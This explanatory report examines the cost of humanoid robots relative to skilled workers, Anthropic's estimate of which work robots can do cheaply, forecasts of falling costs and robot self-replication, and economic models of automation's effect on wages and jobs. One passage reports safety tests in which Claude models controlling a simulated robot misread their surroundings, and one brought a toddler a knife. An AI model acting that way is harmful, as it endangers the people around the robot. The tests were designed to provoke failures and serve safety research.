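A half-speed robot could still be worth having if it works long hours. The Walker S2 can change its own battery, so it can run almost continuously. In 20 hours at half a worker's speed, with three minutes of human help per hour, it would save nine hours of labour. Slow, continuous work suits jobs such as sorting parts overnight. On a line that moves at a fixed pace, the factory would have to slow the line or use two robots to replace each worker.

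Remote operators also count towards h. Interact Analysis expects humanoids to remain partly autonomous in the near term, with people controlling them remotely during complex or hazardous tasks. A robot that needs one operator's full attention saves no labour, though it may make the work safer or let someone do it from elsewhere.

### Skilled work and staffing

Few of these deployments involve skilled trade work. At Spartanburg, Figure 02 did the loading for a welding operation, while an industrial robot did the welding. Digit carries totes, and Atlas is learning to sort and fetch. These tasks overlap with skilled jobs mainly when a machinist loads her own machine or an assembler collects her own parts.

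The pilot in Leipzig comes closer because it includes battery assembly, although handling parts in an assembly area is much easier than assembling them. Robert says AEON can also inspect parts, which would mean doing some of the work of inspectors. In aerospace, no published evidence from Airbus's trials yet shows a humanoid assembling aircraft in production.

Most of these robots also do one task in one controlled area, so factories aren't yet getting much benefit from their ability to learn other tasks. Robert argues that a large fleet will be worthwhile only if the robots can move between jobs as demand changes. Hexagon and Schaeffler have a plan that could grow to 1,000 robots, which would test that argument.

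None of the companies has published a staffing change that it attributes to these robots. BMW presents humanoids as an addition to its existing automation, and its stated goal in Leipzig is "to relieve employees", according to King (2026), in *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots*. Schaeffler has moved some workers into higher-level jobs as Digit took over carrying bins, but that doesn't show whether the plant later hired fewer people.

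The deployments are also too small to affect employment much. Even if Figure 02 worked as fast as a person and needed no help, its 1,250 hours at Spartanburg would equal about 60 percent of one full-time worker's year. Hyundai's plan is large enough to affect employment. If 25,000 robots each worked two shifts a day at half a worker's speed, they could do the work of 25,000 people, minus the work of looking after them. Hyundai's union is already contesting the plan.

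## When a robot costs less than a skilled worker

Plans like Hyundai's make financial sense only if robots do the work for less than people would. The robot's price is a poor guide to this, because a cheap robot that works slowly and stands idle at night can cost more per finished part than an expensive one that runs two shifts.

### The cost of an hour's work

The robot's total annual cost to the factory, A, includes a share of the purchase price, a share of the integration cost (the tooling, fixtures, safety measures, programming and testing needed to fit the robot into production), maintenance, power, software, and the time of the people who supervise it. Dividing A by H, the number of hours the robot runs in a year, gives its cost per running hour.

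The robot may get less done in that hour than a worker would. The factory therefore also has to divide by v, the robot's speed relative to a worker's, and by y, its yield relative to a worker's, where yield is the share of parts that come out right:

cost per human-equivalent hour = A ÷ (H × v × y)

A human-equivalent hour is the amount of good work that a person does in an hour. A robot is cost-competitive on a task when its cost per human-equivalent hour is no higher than the full hourly cost of the worker.

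The following costs are illustrative. They describe a general-purpose robot that loads machines and does simple finishing work in a machine shop.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Robot, $120,000 spread over five years | $24,000 |
| Integration, $75,000 spread over five years | $15,000 |
| Maintenance | $10,000 |
| Power and software | $4,000 |
| Supervision, 300 hours at $40 | $12,000 |
| Total | $65,000 |

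If the robot runs 3,600 hours a year, or about two shifts, each running hour costs $18. If it works at half a person's speed with the same yield, a human-equivalent hour costs $36. If the shop runs only one shift, the same yearly cost is spread over 1,800 hours, and the figure doubles to $72. But a robot that runs half as long needs less supervision, and halving the supervision lowers the figure to about $66.

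The median machinist earns $28.24 an hour. Assuming payroll taxes, paid leave and other benefits add 40 percent, she costs the shop about $40 an hour. At that rate, the half-speed robot is slightly cheaper than she is on two shifts and much more expensive on one, with the break-even point at 3,250 running hours a year.

Dividing by yield works well only for cheap parts. Suppose the robot spoils one more part in every hundred than the machinist does, and she finishes ten an hour. The lost output adds less than 40 cents to the $36. But if each part already contains $300 of metal and earlier machining, the extra scrap costs about $30 per human-equivalent hour, and the robot is no longer competitive. Aerospace shops often work on parts worth far more than that, so a small difference in yield can matter more to them than the robot's price.

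### When the robot covers only part of the job

So far the comparison has assumed that each hour of robot time the shop buys replaces an hour of the machinist's. Suppose instead that the robot can do 60 percent of her job. She works 2,000 hours a year and costs $80,000, so the robot could take over 1,200 hours, worth $48,000. A shop with one machinist would pay $65,000 to save $48,000, or $54 for each hour the robot took over.

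A larger shop could do better if it kept the robot running 3,600 hours a year. At half human speed, the robot would do 1,800 hours of a machinist's work, which is as much suitable work as one and a half machinists have. The shop would save $72,000 of labour a year at a cost of $65,000. That $7,000 margin would disappear if the robot needed another 25 minutes of help per shift, or if the freed time came in ten-minute gaps that nobody could use.

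The machinist who made a dozen brackets would gain even less, because swapping parts and watching the machine took only two hours of her day. That is about 500 hours a year, and the robot would cost $130 for each hour.

The machinist's pay may also be the wrong benchmark. Robots tend to take over the easier parts of a skilled job first, and a shop can give those to a less experienced person. A technician paid $20 an hour would cost about $28 with the same allowance for benefits, less than the robot's $36. Hadrian hires technicians at about $20 an hour for its automated machining stations. To replace skilled labour profitably, a robot has to be cheaper than every other way of doing the task, including reorganising the work among people.

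On the other hand, a shop that can't find a machinist at any reasonable wage would compare the robot's cost with the profit on the orders it turns away, so it might sensibly buy a robot that costs more per hour than a worker.

### Why published estimates differ so much

Estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) traces much of the gap to what each estimate includes. The consultancy Roland Berger's $2 estimate covers energy, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12. The figure above $35 comes from reports on early industrial deployments, where robots often stand idle and need a lot of supervision.

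Chaddha and Minevich give the example of a $90,000 robot that lasts five years. If it runs 2,000 hours a year, the hardware costs $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses might bring the total to about $12. If it runs 1,000 hours a year, the hardware alone costs $18 an hour.

Agility Robotics has published an unusually detailed cost model in a filing for its planned stock market listing. Chaddha and Minevich report that Agility estimates its next robot will cost roughly $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. That is $40 an hour if the robot works one shift and $20 if it works two. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30 an hour in total, so the robot is cheaper if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year.

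This comparison treats an hour of the robot's time as equal to an hour of the worker's. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one person. If that ratio applied to Agility's robot, the two-shift cost would be $40 per human-equivalent hour, and the robot would have to run for more than 5,300 hours a year to break even, or nearly 15 hours every day. A warehouse that operates around the clock could run a robot that much, but few small machine shops could.

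Few rental rates are public, but Agility's three-year contract for 1,000 robots gives an indication. It is worth $300 million if Agility meets its milestones, or about $100,000 per robot per year. On two shifts, that is $25 per running hour. Renting moves some of the risk to Agility, because a customer who stops paying when the robot doesn't work loses less than one who bought it, but the customer still has to find enough work to fill those hours.

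The formula also helps explain why buyers disagree about which kind of robot to choose. A machine built for one task might work at twice a person's speed but have only 900 hours of suitable work a year. A general-purpose robot might work at half a person's speed but fill 3,600 hours by moving between tasks. Both produce 1,800 human-equivalent hours, so neither has an advantage if their yearly costs are the same. Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that investors are backing both kinds. Tesla designed its Optimus production line to make a million humanoids a year, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $1.7 billion investment in Atoms, whose founder, Travis Kalanick, thinks industrial work needs specialised machines.

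### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

*What work can robots do?* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, applies this kind of comparison to nearly every US occupation. It defines a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, so its results cover self-driving vehicles and specialised factory machines as well as humanoids.

The researchers began with about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 occupations. They weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and the number of people in the occupation, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean report on the study. Claude did much of the rating, helping to analyse the jobs, estimate how long each task takes, judge whether existing robots can do it, and estimate what that would cost (Nakamura, 2026, *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*).

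The ratings of ability have four levels, based on where robots can do a task. At the lowest level, they can't do it anywhere. At the second, they can do it only in a place designed for them, such as an assembly line. At the third, they can do it in a fairly orderly workplace shared with people, such as a warehouse. At the highest, they can do it in unpredictable surroundings, such as streets.

Physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working time. Robots can do 74 percent of that physical work in at least one setting, or 34 percent of all working time. Palihapitiya reports that about two-thirds of that 34 percent is in spaces built for robots.

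| Type of work | Share of US working time |
|---|---|
| Not physical | 54% |
| Physical, but robots can't do it in any setting | 12% |
| Robots can do it in spaces built for them | About 23% |
| Robots can do it in more ordinary or unpredictable settings | About 11% |

The researchers estimated what it would cost per year for robots to do as much work as a person, including purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision. Robots were cheaper for only 0.3 percent of working time, which is less than one hundredth of the work they can do. If hours were spread evenly across jobs, that would still equal about 470,000 American jobs, many times the number of humanoids now in factories worldwide.

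Packing is among the cheapest jobs to automate. 최 reports that robots can do 97 percent of it and compete on cost. Driving and warehouse jobs are also highly exposed to automation, while nursing and general repair are not.

The clearest result among skilled production jobs is for welding. A robot with cameras and AI can make a weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and check the quality of the joint. Automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. This fits the experience of shipyards so far, where robots weld repetitive joints and people prepare the pieces and weld the difficult joints.

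Machinists and aircraft assemblers probably face a similar problem, because they have a similar mix of tasks. To automate all of a machinist's physical work, a shop would need a robot to load the machine, plus equipment for fixturing, measuring, clearing chips and changing cutters. Each item would add to the cost, and the equipment for the less common tasks would sit idle most of the time.

### Why the worked example looks more favourable

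The half-speed robot costs slightly less than a machinist on two shifts, yet Anthropic found robots too expensive for nearly all work. The two results are compatible because the example favours the robot. It assumes two full shifts of work in a shop that already suits the robot, and it leaves everything difficult to a person. Anthropic's estimate covers all American workplaces, including the many where a task comes up for only an hour or two a day.

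The welding result shows how quickly costs rise in less favourable conditions. The median welder earns $25.84 an hour, or about $36 with 40 percent added for benefits, so five times the human cost is roughly $180. The robot in the example would cost that much per human-equivalent hour if it ran for one shift at a fifth of a person's speed, or for one shift at half speed if the extra equipment for lifting, climbing and checking multiplied its yearly cost by 2.5.

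A calculation for the particular shop is more useful to a factory owner than the 0.3 percent figure, because a plant with long runs, two shifts and one repetitive task could be among the exceptions. The worked example doesn't show how many such plants there are, so it is less useful to an economist.

### How much to trust the study

Claude estimated most of these costs from various documents, not from measurements in factories. Where nobody had shown a robot doing a task, the study sometimes inferred from similar tasks whether a robot could do it. Language models are trained partly on vendors' announcements, which could make the ability ratings too high. Their training data may also include too little about recent price cuts, which would make the cost estimates too high.

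The 0.3 percent figure is sensitive to errors of this kind. 최 reports that a further 20 percent fall in robot prices would raise the share to 0.8 percent, so if Claude overestimated every cost by a quarter, the true share today is already about 0.8 percent. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that robots are too expensive for most work is much safer. The share would reach 10 percent only if costs were about 70 percent lower, which would mean Claude had overestimated them more than threefold.

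*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) is a partial check on the ability ratings. Its researchers listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and crossing rough ground, and had a language model score how closely each relates to 52 human abilities. They then combined the scores for 774 occupations. Like Anthropic, they found more exposure in jobs that pay less and require less education. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies used language models, which might make the same mistakes. The researchers call their measure an upper bound because it leaves out cost and adoption.

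Anthropic also held wages and the content of jobs fixed. Both assumptions probably make automation look slower than it would be. If wages rise, robots become cheaper relative to workers even if their price stays the same. Employers can also redesign a job around a robot, as Hadrian did when it split the machinist's work between engineers and technicians.

The study also found that over the past 50 years, employment and pay fell further in jobs with more exposure to robots than in other jobs. This correlation doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, was caused by robots. The exposed workers were more likely to be men and had less education and lower pay, and many of them would have been vulnerable to import competition and weaker unions even without robots.

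The 0.3 percent is consistent with the finding that robots reduced employment, because the study behind that figure looks at tasks that people still do. Spot welding in car plants, for example, no longer takes up much of anyone's working day. The figure mostly measures work that employers could profitably automate now but haven't yet, and it leaves out work they have already automated.

### How fast costs could fall

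Anthropic's best-known forecast is that robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10 percent of work if prices keep falling as they have in the past, by about 3 percent a year. The number of years n needed for costs to fall by a fraction f, at a yearly rate of decline r, is

n = ln(1 − f) ÷ ln(1 − r)

At a decline of 3 percent a year (r = 0.03), a 70 percent fall in cost (f = 0.7) takes about 40 years (n). Welding robots cost five times as much as a person, so their cost would need to fall 80 percent. Palihapitiya reports that in Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times as fast as in the past and the share reaches 10 percent around 2040. That corresponds to an average cost decline of about 8 percent a year.

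| Yearly fall in robot costs | Years until 10% of work is cost-competitive | Years until welding is cost-competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, the past trend | 40 | 53 |
| 8%, roughly the average in the fastest scenario | 14 | 19 |
| 12%, four times the past trend | 9 | 13 |

Rising wages would shorten all of these periods. If wages grew by 1 percent a year while robot costs fell by 3 percent, the 40-year period would shrink to 30 years.

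The most familiar argument for expecting faster change is that humanoids will get cheaper. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to build a product as they make more of it. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative production doubled. Manufacturers have built roughly 60,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. Five more doublings would bring the total to 1.9 million, about two years' output at Tesla's planned rate. If each doubling cut the price by 20 percent, humanoids would then cost about a third of what they do today.

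In the worked example, however, that would cut the yearly cost by only a quarter, from $65,000 to about $49,000. Even if the robot were free, the shop would spend $41,000 a year on integration, maintenance, power, software and supervision. Mass production of humanoids can't deliver a 70 percent reduction unless the other costs fall or the robots get more done.

Faster robots would make a bigger difference. Anthropic measures cost per unit of work, so doubling a robot's speed halves that cost. Falling prices would take 23 years to do the same at their past rate of decline. Software can sometimes produce gains that large within a single project. For example, practice nearly tripled the rate at which Xu and colleagues' robot inserted Ethernet plugs. That gain applied to one phase of one task, and a factory would need similar gains across everything the robot does.

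The past trend comes mostly from machines that got no faster after installation. Robots that learn can improve while they are in use, so 40 years is probably too long, though it is harder to say by how much. If the robot in the example cost a third of its present price and matched a person's speed, a human-equivalent hour on two shifts would cost less than $14, compared with $36 now. Most of that saving would come from the gain in speed.

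### AI that speeds up robotics

Progress in AI could reduce several of these costs at once, because much of the work of installing and improving robots is programming. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a test in August 2025 in which two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts tried to get a four-legged robot to do a series of tasks. The team that had help from Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, faster. The model couldn't do the tasks alone, and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed every task that the participants had finished, without human help and about 20 times faster than the faster team.

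This is strong evidence that AI can now do some engineering work that used to delay robot projects. It applies most directly to the programming and testing part of integration costs. The model can't machine a fixture or install a safety fence. In the worked example, removing the entire integration cost would lower the yearly total by 23 percent. Ilie and colleagues say that language models are far from having solved robotics.

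AI could matter more by making robots better at the work itself. According to Palihapitiya, Figure tested a robot in 30 homes that were new to the robot. Adding video of people to the training data raised the share of tasks it completed from 9 to 56 percent.

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that the speed of progress will depend on the supply of high-quality training data and on how well developers combine large models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* responds to this kind of objection by arguing that an accurate and efficient simulator would produce abundant data, and that AI could help build one well before it can do everything people do, because the work is mainly programming and physics. The disagreement is largely about whether simulated friction, bending and wear can become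 accurate enough. They may already be accurate enough for loading boxes, but fitting an aircraft part with a tight clearance is a much harder test.

Past mistakes in forecasting robots are also a good reason to distrust confident dates. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. They still think the evidence is mounting that general-purpose robots are coming. The earlier mistakes are weak evidence about the systems that people are building now.

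The same researchers had five Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models nearly always gave safe answers to questions about these situations in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict what would happen in a factory. But a manufacturer couldn't safely cut the cost of a supervisor just because a model gives sensible answers about safety.

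### Robots that build robots

The most radical forecasts assume that robots will eventually make more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that this could make physical industry grow extremely fast. They expect this growth to begin after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and to be slower at first because building factories takes longer than copying software.

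Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a summary of the argument, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. In the second, robots replace the workers and run factories by themselves. The third depends on nanotechnology, or manufacturing at the scale of molecules. The summary also predicts that new industry would supply more energy and computing power for AI, so AI and industry would each help the other grow.

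The second stage depends on how long a set of robots and factories takes to produce another set like itself. If that doubling time is T, and the number of robots starts at N₀, then after t years there are

N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose we start with 100,000 robots. If the number doubles every year, there are about 100 million after ten years. If it doubles every five years, there are 400,000, which an ordinary car company could match. To double, the system has to reproduce everything it needs, including the machine tools, motors, chips, power supply and mines.

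A small amount of remaining human work can also hold the process back. Suppose robots do a share a of the labour needed to make a robot, and the number of human workers stays fixed. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − a)

At 90 percent automation, the same workforce could support ten times the output, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. Further growth would require hiring more people or automating the last few tasks. These would probably include setting up machine tools, routing wires and diagnosing unusual faults, which people still do today. Until those tasks were automated, the skilled workers who could do them would be very valuable.

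*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* summarises a series of articles that reaches a similar conclusion to Davidson and Hadshar's through a different argument. The series assumes that AI and robots have automated labour, and finds that physical growth would be faster than ever before even without better production technology. Changes in processes and technology would make it faster still. This addresses the objection that robots would first need to invent new ways of making things, but not the earlier problem of getting robots to do all the existing work at a tolerable cost.

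If Anthropic's cost estimates are even roughly right, building robots entirely with robots today would cost far more than employing people to build them. Robots would therefore have to do much more per hour before an industrial explosion could begin, and AI research could make that possible much sooner than past price trends imply. One early sign would be a steady fall in the hours of skilled labour a robot maker and its suppliers need to build each robot.

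## How automated tasks change wages and employment

If robots take over 30 percent of the tasks in a factory, the factory won't necessarily employ 30 percent fewer people. It may sell more because its costs have fallen, and some workers may move to tasks that didn't exist before. The outcome depends heavily on how much money the robots save and how much more customers buy when the price falls.

### Three effects on the wage bill

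Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks. Making a steel frame, for example, involves cutting the metal, fitting the pieces together, welding them and checking the result. If a machine can do a task, the firm uses either the machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. Automation adds to the tasks that machines can do.

The total amount that employers pay their workers is

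wage bill = output × labour's share

where output is the value of what firms produce and labour's share is the fraction of it that goes to workers. Automation changes both terms. When machines take over tasks that people did, labour's share falls, which is the displacement effect. When production becomes cheaper, firms can cut prices and sell more, which is the productivity effect. Customers who pay less for one product also have money left to spend on others, so some of the extra demand for labour appears in other industries. New tasks that people do better than machines raise labour's share again, which is the reinstatement effect. For small changes, the percentages simply add up:

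change in wage bill ≈ productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

A smaller wage bill can mean fewer jobs, lower pay or both. A factory that automates alone still has to pay roughly the going rate, so it saves mostly by cutting jobs. If a whole trade automates at once, the displaced workers compete for the jobs that remain, and pay falls too.

The displacement effect is just as large when a robot is barely cheaper than a worker as when it is far cheaper. Suppose an hour of a machinist's work costs $40 and a robot can do the same work for $39. A shop that switches to the robot removes $40 of labour costs but saves only $1. If the robot cost $10, the shop would remove the same $40 but save $30, which could pay for a much larger price cut. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the $39 robot "so-so". General-purpose robots may well start out this way, because employers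 can start buying them as soon as they are slightly cheaper than workers.

Some robots are worth buying only because a worker earns more than she could elsewhere. Suppose the $40-an-hour machinist could get only $30 from another employer, and a robot does her work for $36. The shop gains $4 an hour and she loses $10, so together they are $6 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) call the extra $10 a rent. It can come from bargaining, licensing rules or custom, and it makes a task more attractive to automate. High pay isn't a rent if other employers would pay as much for the same skill. The argument therefore applies better to a unionised assembler in a town with one aircraft plant than to a machinist with a dozen possible employers.

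New tasks have created many jobs in the past. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. This work tends to pay more, because few people have the expertise for it at first. But the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that new tasks have offset less of the displacement in recent decades than they used to.

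### A plant with 1,000 workers

Consider an illustrative plant with 1,000 production workers, each of whom costs $80,000 a year. Labour makes up 25 percent of the plant's costs. Robots take over 30 percent of the workers' tasks and do them for 40 percent less. The plant's total cost per unit falls by

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 3 percent

Suppose the plant passes all of this on to its customers. The rise in sales then depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise for each 1 percent cut in price. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 4.5 percent. Each unit now takes 70 percent as much human work as before, so the plant needs

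1,000 × 0.70 × 1.045 ≈ 730 workers

The wage bill also falls, from $80 million to about $58.5 million. Labour's share drops from 25 to 18 percent, while the value of sales rises by only 1.4 percent because the plant sells more units at a lower price.

To keep all 1,000 workers when each unit takes only 70 percent as much labor, the plant would have to produce about 43 percent more (1 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.43). A 3 percent price cut would raise demand that much only if the price elasticity of demand were about 14. Cheaper robots would help preserve these jobs less than one might expect.

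| Saving on the automated tasks | Fall in price | Rise in output | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.6% | About 700 |
| 40% | 3% | 4.5% | About 730 |
| 100% (free robots) | 7.5% | 11.3% | About 780 |

Even if the robots were free, the plant would have about 220 fewer jobs. Labour made up a quarter of its costs before automation, so automating 30 percent of the labour can cut the price by at most 7.5 percent, which wouldn't raise sales enough to make up for the lost jobs.

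Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives a common rule of thumb that higher productivity adds jobs when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1. This works if the price falls as fast as the labour needed for each unit, as it might for a service whose cost is almost entirely labour. In the plant, labour per unit falls by 30 percent but the price falls by only 3 percent, so an elasticity of 1.5 is far too low to prevent job losses. The rule is too optimistic for most factories because they spend heavily on materials and equipment.

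Demand for a single plant's products can be much more elastic than demand for the whole industry's, because a small price cut may win orders from competitors. Some of the jobs the plant keeps would then be offset by job losses at other plants.

The plant will also need people to supervise and repair the robots. The robots cost 60 percent as much as the workers who used to do the same tasks. Even if the plant spent that entire amount on supervisors and technicians at $80,000 each, it would add only about 190 jobs, for a total of 920. It can't restore the other 80 jobs by hiring more supervisors, because their pay would use up the savings that made the robots worthwhile. Those jobs would have to come from new work that customers will pay for, such as making customised parts.

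### When orders exceed capacity

The calculation looks better for workers if the plant already has more orders than it can fill. It can then sell more without cutting its price, so its output depends on how fast it can produce.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that removed a bottleneck of this kind. One operator in a motor factory soldered cables by hand, checked the finished motors and ran a machine that dips circuit boards. She could do only one task at a time, and the three together took 319 seconds, including 163 for soldering. A robot now solders while she does the other two tasks. She also loads and unloads parts and restarts the machine when it stops.

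The dipping and checking used to take 156 seconds. If the extra chores took no time and the robot kept up, the operator could handle about twice as many motors. The factory would still need her full time if it could sell that many, but only about half her time if it couldn't.

Likewise, the plant with 1,000 workers could make 43 percent more with the same staff after automation, so employment holds if the plant can sell that much and every other stage of production can keep up. Suppose the robots speed up welding, but the paint shop can handle only 20 percent more output. The plant then needs about 840 workers until it expands the paint shop. It needs even fewer if the painters used to spend part of the day waiting for welded parts, because the existing painters can handle some of the extra output.

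A backlog eventually runs out. Suppose the plant used to make 100 units a year, receives 100 new orders a year, and has 300 unfilled orders. If it now makes 143 units a year, it will clear the backlog in about seven years. After that it will need only about 700 workers, unless faster delivery or lower prices have attracted more orders. Seven years might be long enough to make many of the cuts through retirement, but it would do little to help an apprentice who expected a whole career in the trade.

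Robots can also do work for which a plant can't find staff, as the sanding robots do at the ambulance maker Life Line. These robots fill vacancies rather than displace workers, at least until more people apply for the jobs.

### Whether the robot takes the hard tasks or the easy ones

The calculations so far count every hour of work equally, but pay in a skilled trade also depends on which tasks the robot takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a worker must be able to do all the tasks in her job that machines don't do, so the hardest of these determines who can get the job. If a machine takes over the hardest task, more people qualify, so employment tends to rise and pay to fall. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people can do it, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall.

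Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk. Computers took over much of the routine work in both jobs between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly their less expert tasks, and their remaining work involved more problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their most expert tasks and were left mainly with counting, stocking and weighing.

| American occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
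|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The same pattern appears across 303 occupations. Apart from this pattern, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

The study has some weaknesses as a guide to factory work. Autor and Thompson measure expertise by how rare and specialised the words in a task's description are. This measure predicts pay well in general, but "weld overhead" uses common words for a skill that takes years to learn well. They also assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. They acknowledge that accounting clerks may instead have lost jobs because customers didn't need much more accounting.

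By this argument, a robot could raise or lower a welder's pay, depending on which welds it takes over. If a conventional robot welds the simple seams, as at HII, the welder spends more of her time on work that a beginner can't do, so her pay should be higher than it would otherwise have been. But if a robot learns to weld the difficult joints too, and a person only loads parts and presses a button, someone with a few weeks of training could do that job. The pay might be the $18 to $20 an hour that Hadrian pays new technicians, compared with the median welder's $25.84.

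Shipyards don't clearly match either case. Someone still needs the skill to fit large, slightly distorted pieces together before the robot can weld them. A robot could therefore take over the most expert welding and still leave a job that few people can do. And because the robot reduces the total human work, the number of welders could fall even if more people qualified.

Employers can also divide the job. A shipyard might hire a few specialists for difficult joints and many operators for everything else, so some welders' pay would rise while others' fell. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that studies can miss much of automation's effect on workers if they assume job boundaries stay fixed.

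### When people's work limits output

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that partial automation can raise workers' income by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer used the O-ring as a metaphor for production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product.

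Imas works through the model. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by her productivity, a. Because every task matters, output is the product of all the qualities, (ah/n)^n. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, she can spend more time on each of the others, and output becomes

θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a welder spends two hours a day on each of four tasks: cleaning the edges, fitting the pieces, welding, and grinding the finished weld. If a robot takes over the welding, she has a third more time for each of the other three. According to the formula, output rises as long as the robot's welds are more than 42 percent as good as hers.

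No shipyard would accept such welds. The formula goes wrong here because it puts no upper limit on quality, so extremely careful grinding can make up for a terrible weld. It is more realistic to treat quality as the chance of doing a task correctly, which can't exceed 100 percent. If the welder does each of the four tasks correctly 98 percent of the time, about 92 percent of her joints are sound. Suppose a robot takes over the welding, and the extra time raises her success rate on the other three tasks to 99 percent. The robot then has to weld correctly at least 95 percent of the time, nearly as often as she did, to avoid making the overall result worse. If it manages 99.5 percent, the share of bad joints falls from about 8 to 3.5 percent.

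Human work can also become more valuable because it limits how fast a shop can produce. Suppose a robot can weld 12 frames an hour, a fitter can prepare only 8, and each finished frame earns the shop $30 after materials. A fitter who could prepare one more frame an hour would be worth another $30 an hour to the shop. But if the shop can hire a second fitter at the ordinary wage, the robot's speed becomes the limit, and preparing more frames earns nothing extra. The bottleneck therefore raises fitters' pay only while few people can do the work. The same condition matters in Autor and Thompson's argument.

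In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) add differences in workers' quality to Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and similarly conclude that automation displaces people from some tasks and increases the reward for skill in the rest. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up a job's exposed tasks overstates displacement when the tasks depend on one another. This is a good reason not to treat 60 percent exposure as the loss of 60 percent of a job. The shop still has to sell more frames, though, before it needs as many people as it did.

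The protection may also end abruptly. Imas argues that employers gain more from automating a task when few other human tasks remain, because automating the last one saves the worker's entire wage. A fitter's pay could rise for years while she is the bottleneck, but the higher pay would give the shop more reason to replace her. For now, the cost of automation protects many of these jobs. Anthropic estimates that automating the rest of a welder's work as well would cost about five times as much as employing her.

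### When few human tasks remain

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task that people can. They assume that the economy needs all kinds of task and can't easily replace one with another. In their model, automation raises wages at first because machines increase the output of automated tasks while people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Later, too many people crowd into the few tasks left, and wages fall.

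Let K be the amount of work that all the machines can do and L the amount that all the people can do. Once the automated share of tasks passes

K ÷ (K + L)

some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do. From then on, a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same amount of work.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, machines can do ten times as much work as people, so this happens when machines can do 10/11, or about 91 percent, of tasks. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, start to fall at about 83 percent, and then lose about 85 percent of their value. Workers would get some of their best pay rises shortly before the collapse, so rising pay for welders wouldn't prove their trade was safe.

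Investment can delay the fall in wages, because building more machines raises K and keeps labour scarce for longer. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. If machines become able to do every task, wages collapse however much people invest. In an intermediate scenario, a burst of automation lowers wages until firms have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

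*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy that has AGI and keeps adding computing power. Machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and delivering goods. People may still do work that the economy can grow without, such as live performance. In both kinds of work, a worker can't earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her, plus the cost of energy if the work is physical. For a machinist, this limit is close to the cost of a human-equivalent hour. If a robot could do her whole job for $14 an hour, no employer would pay her more than that. As computing power grows, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

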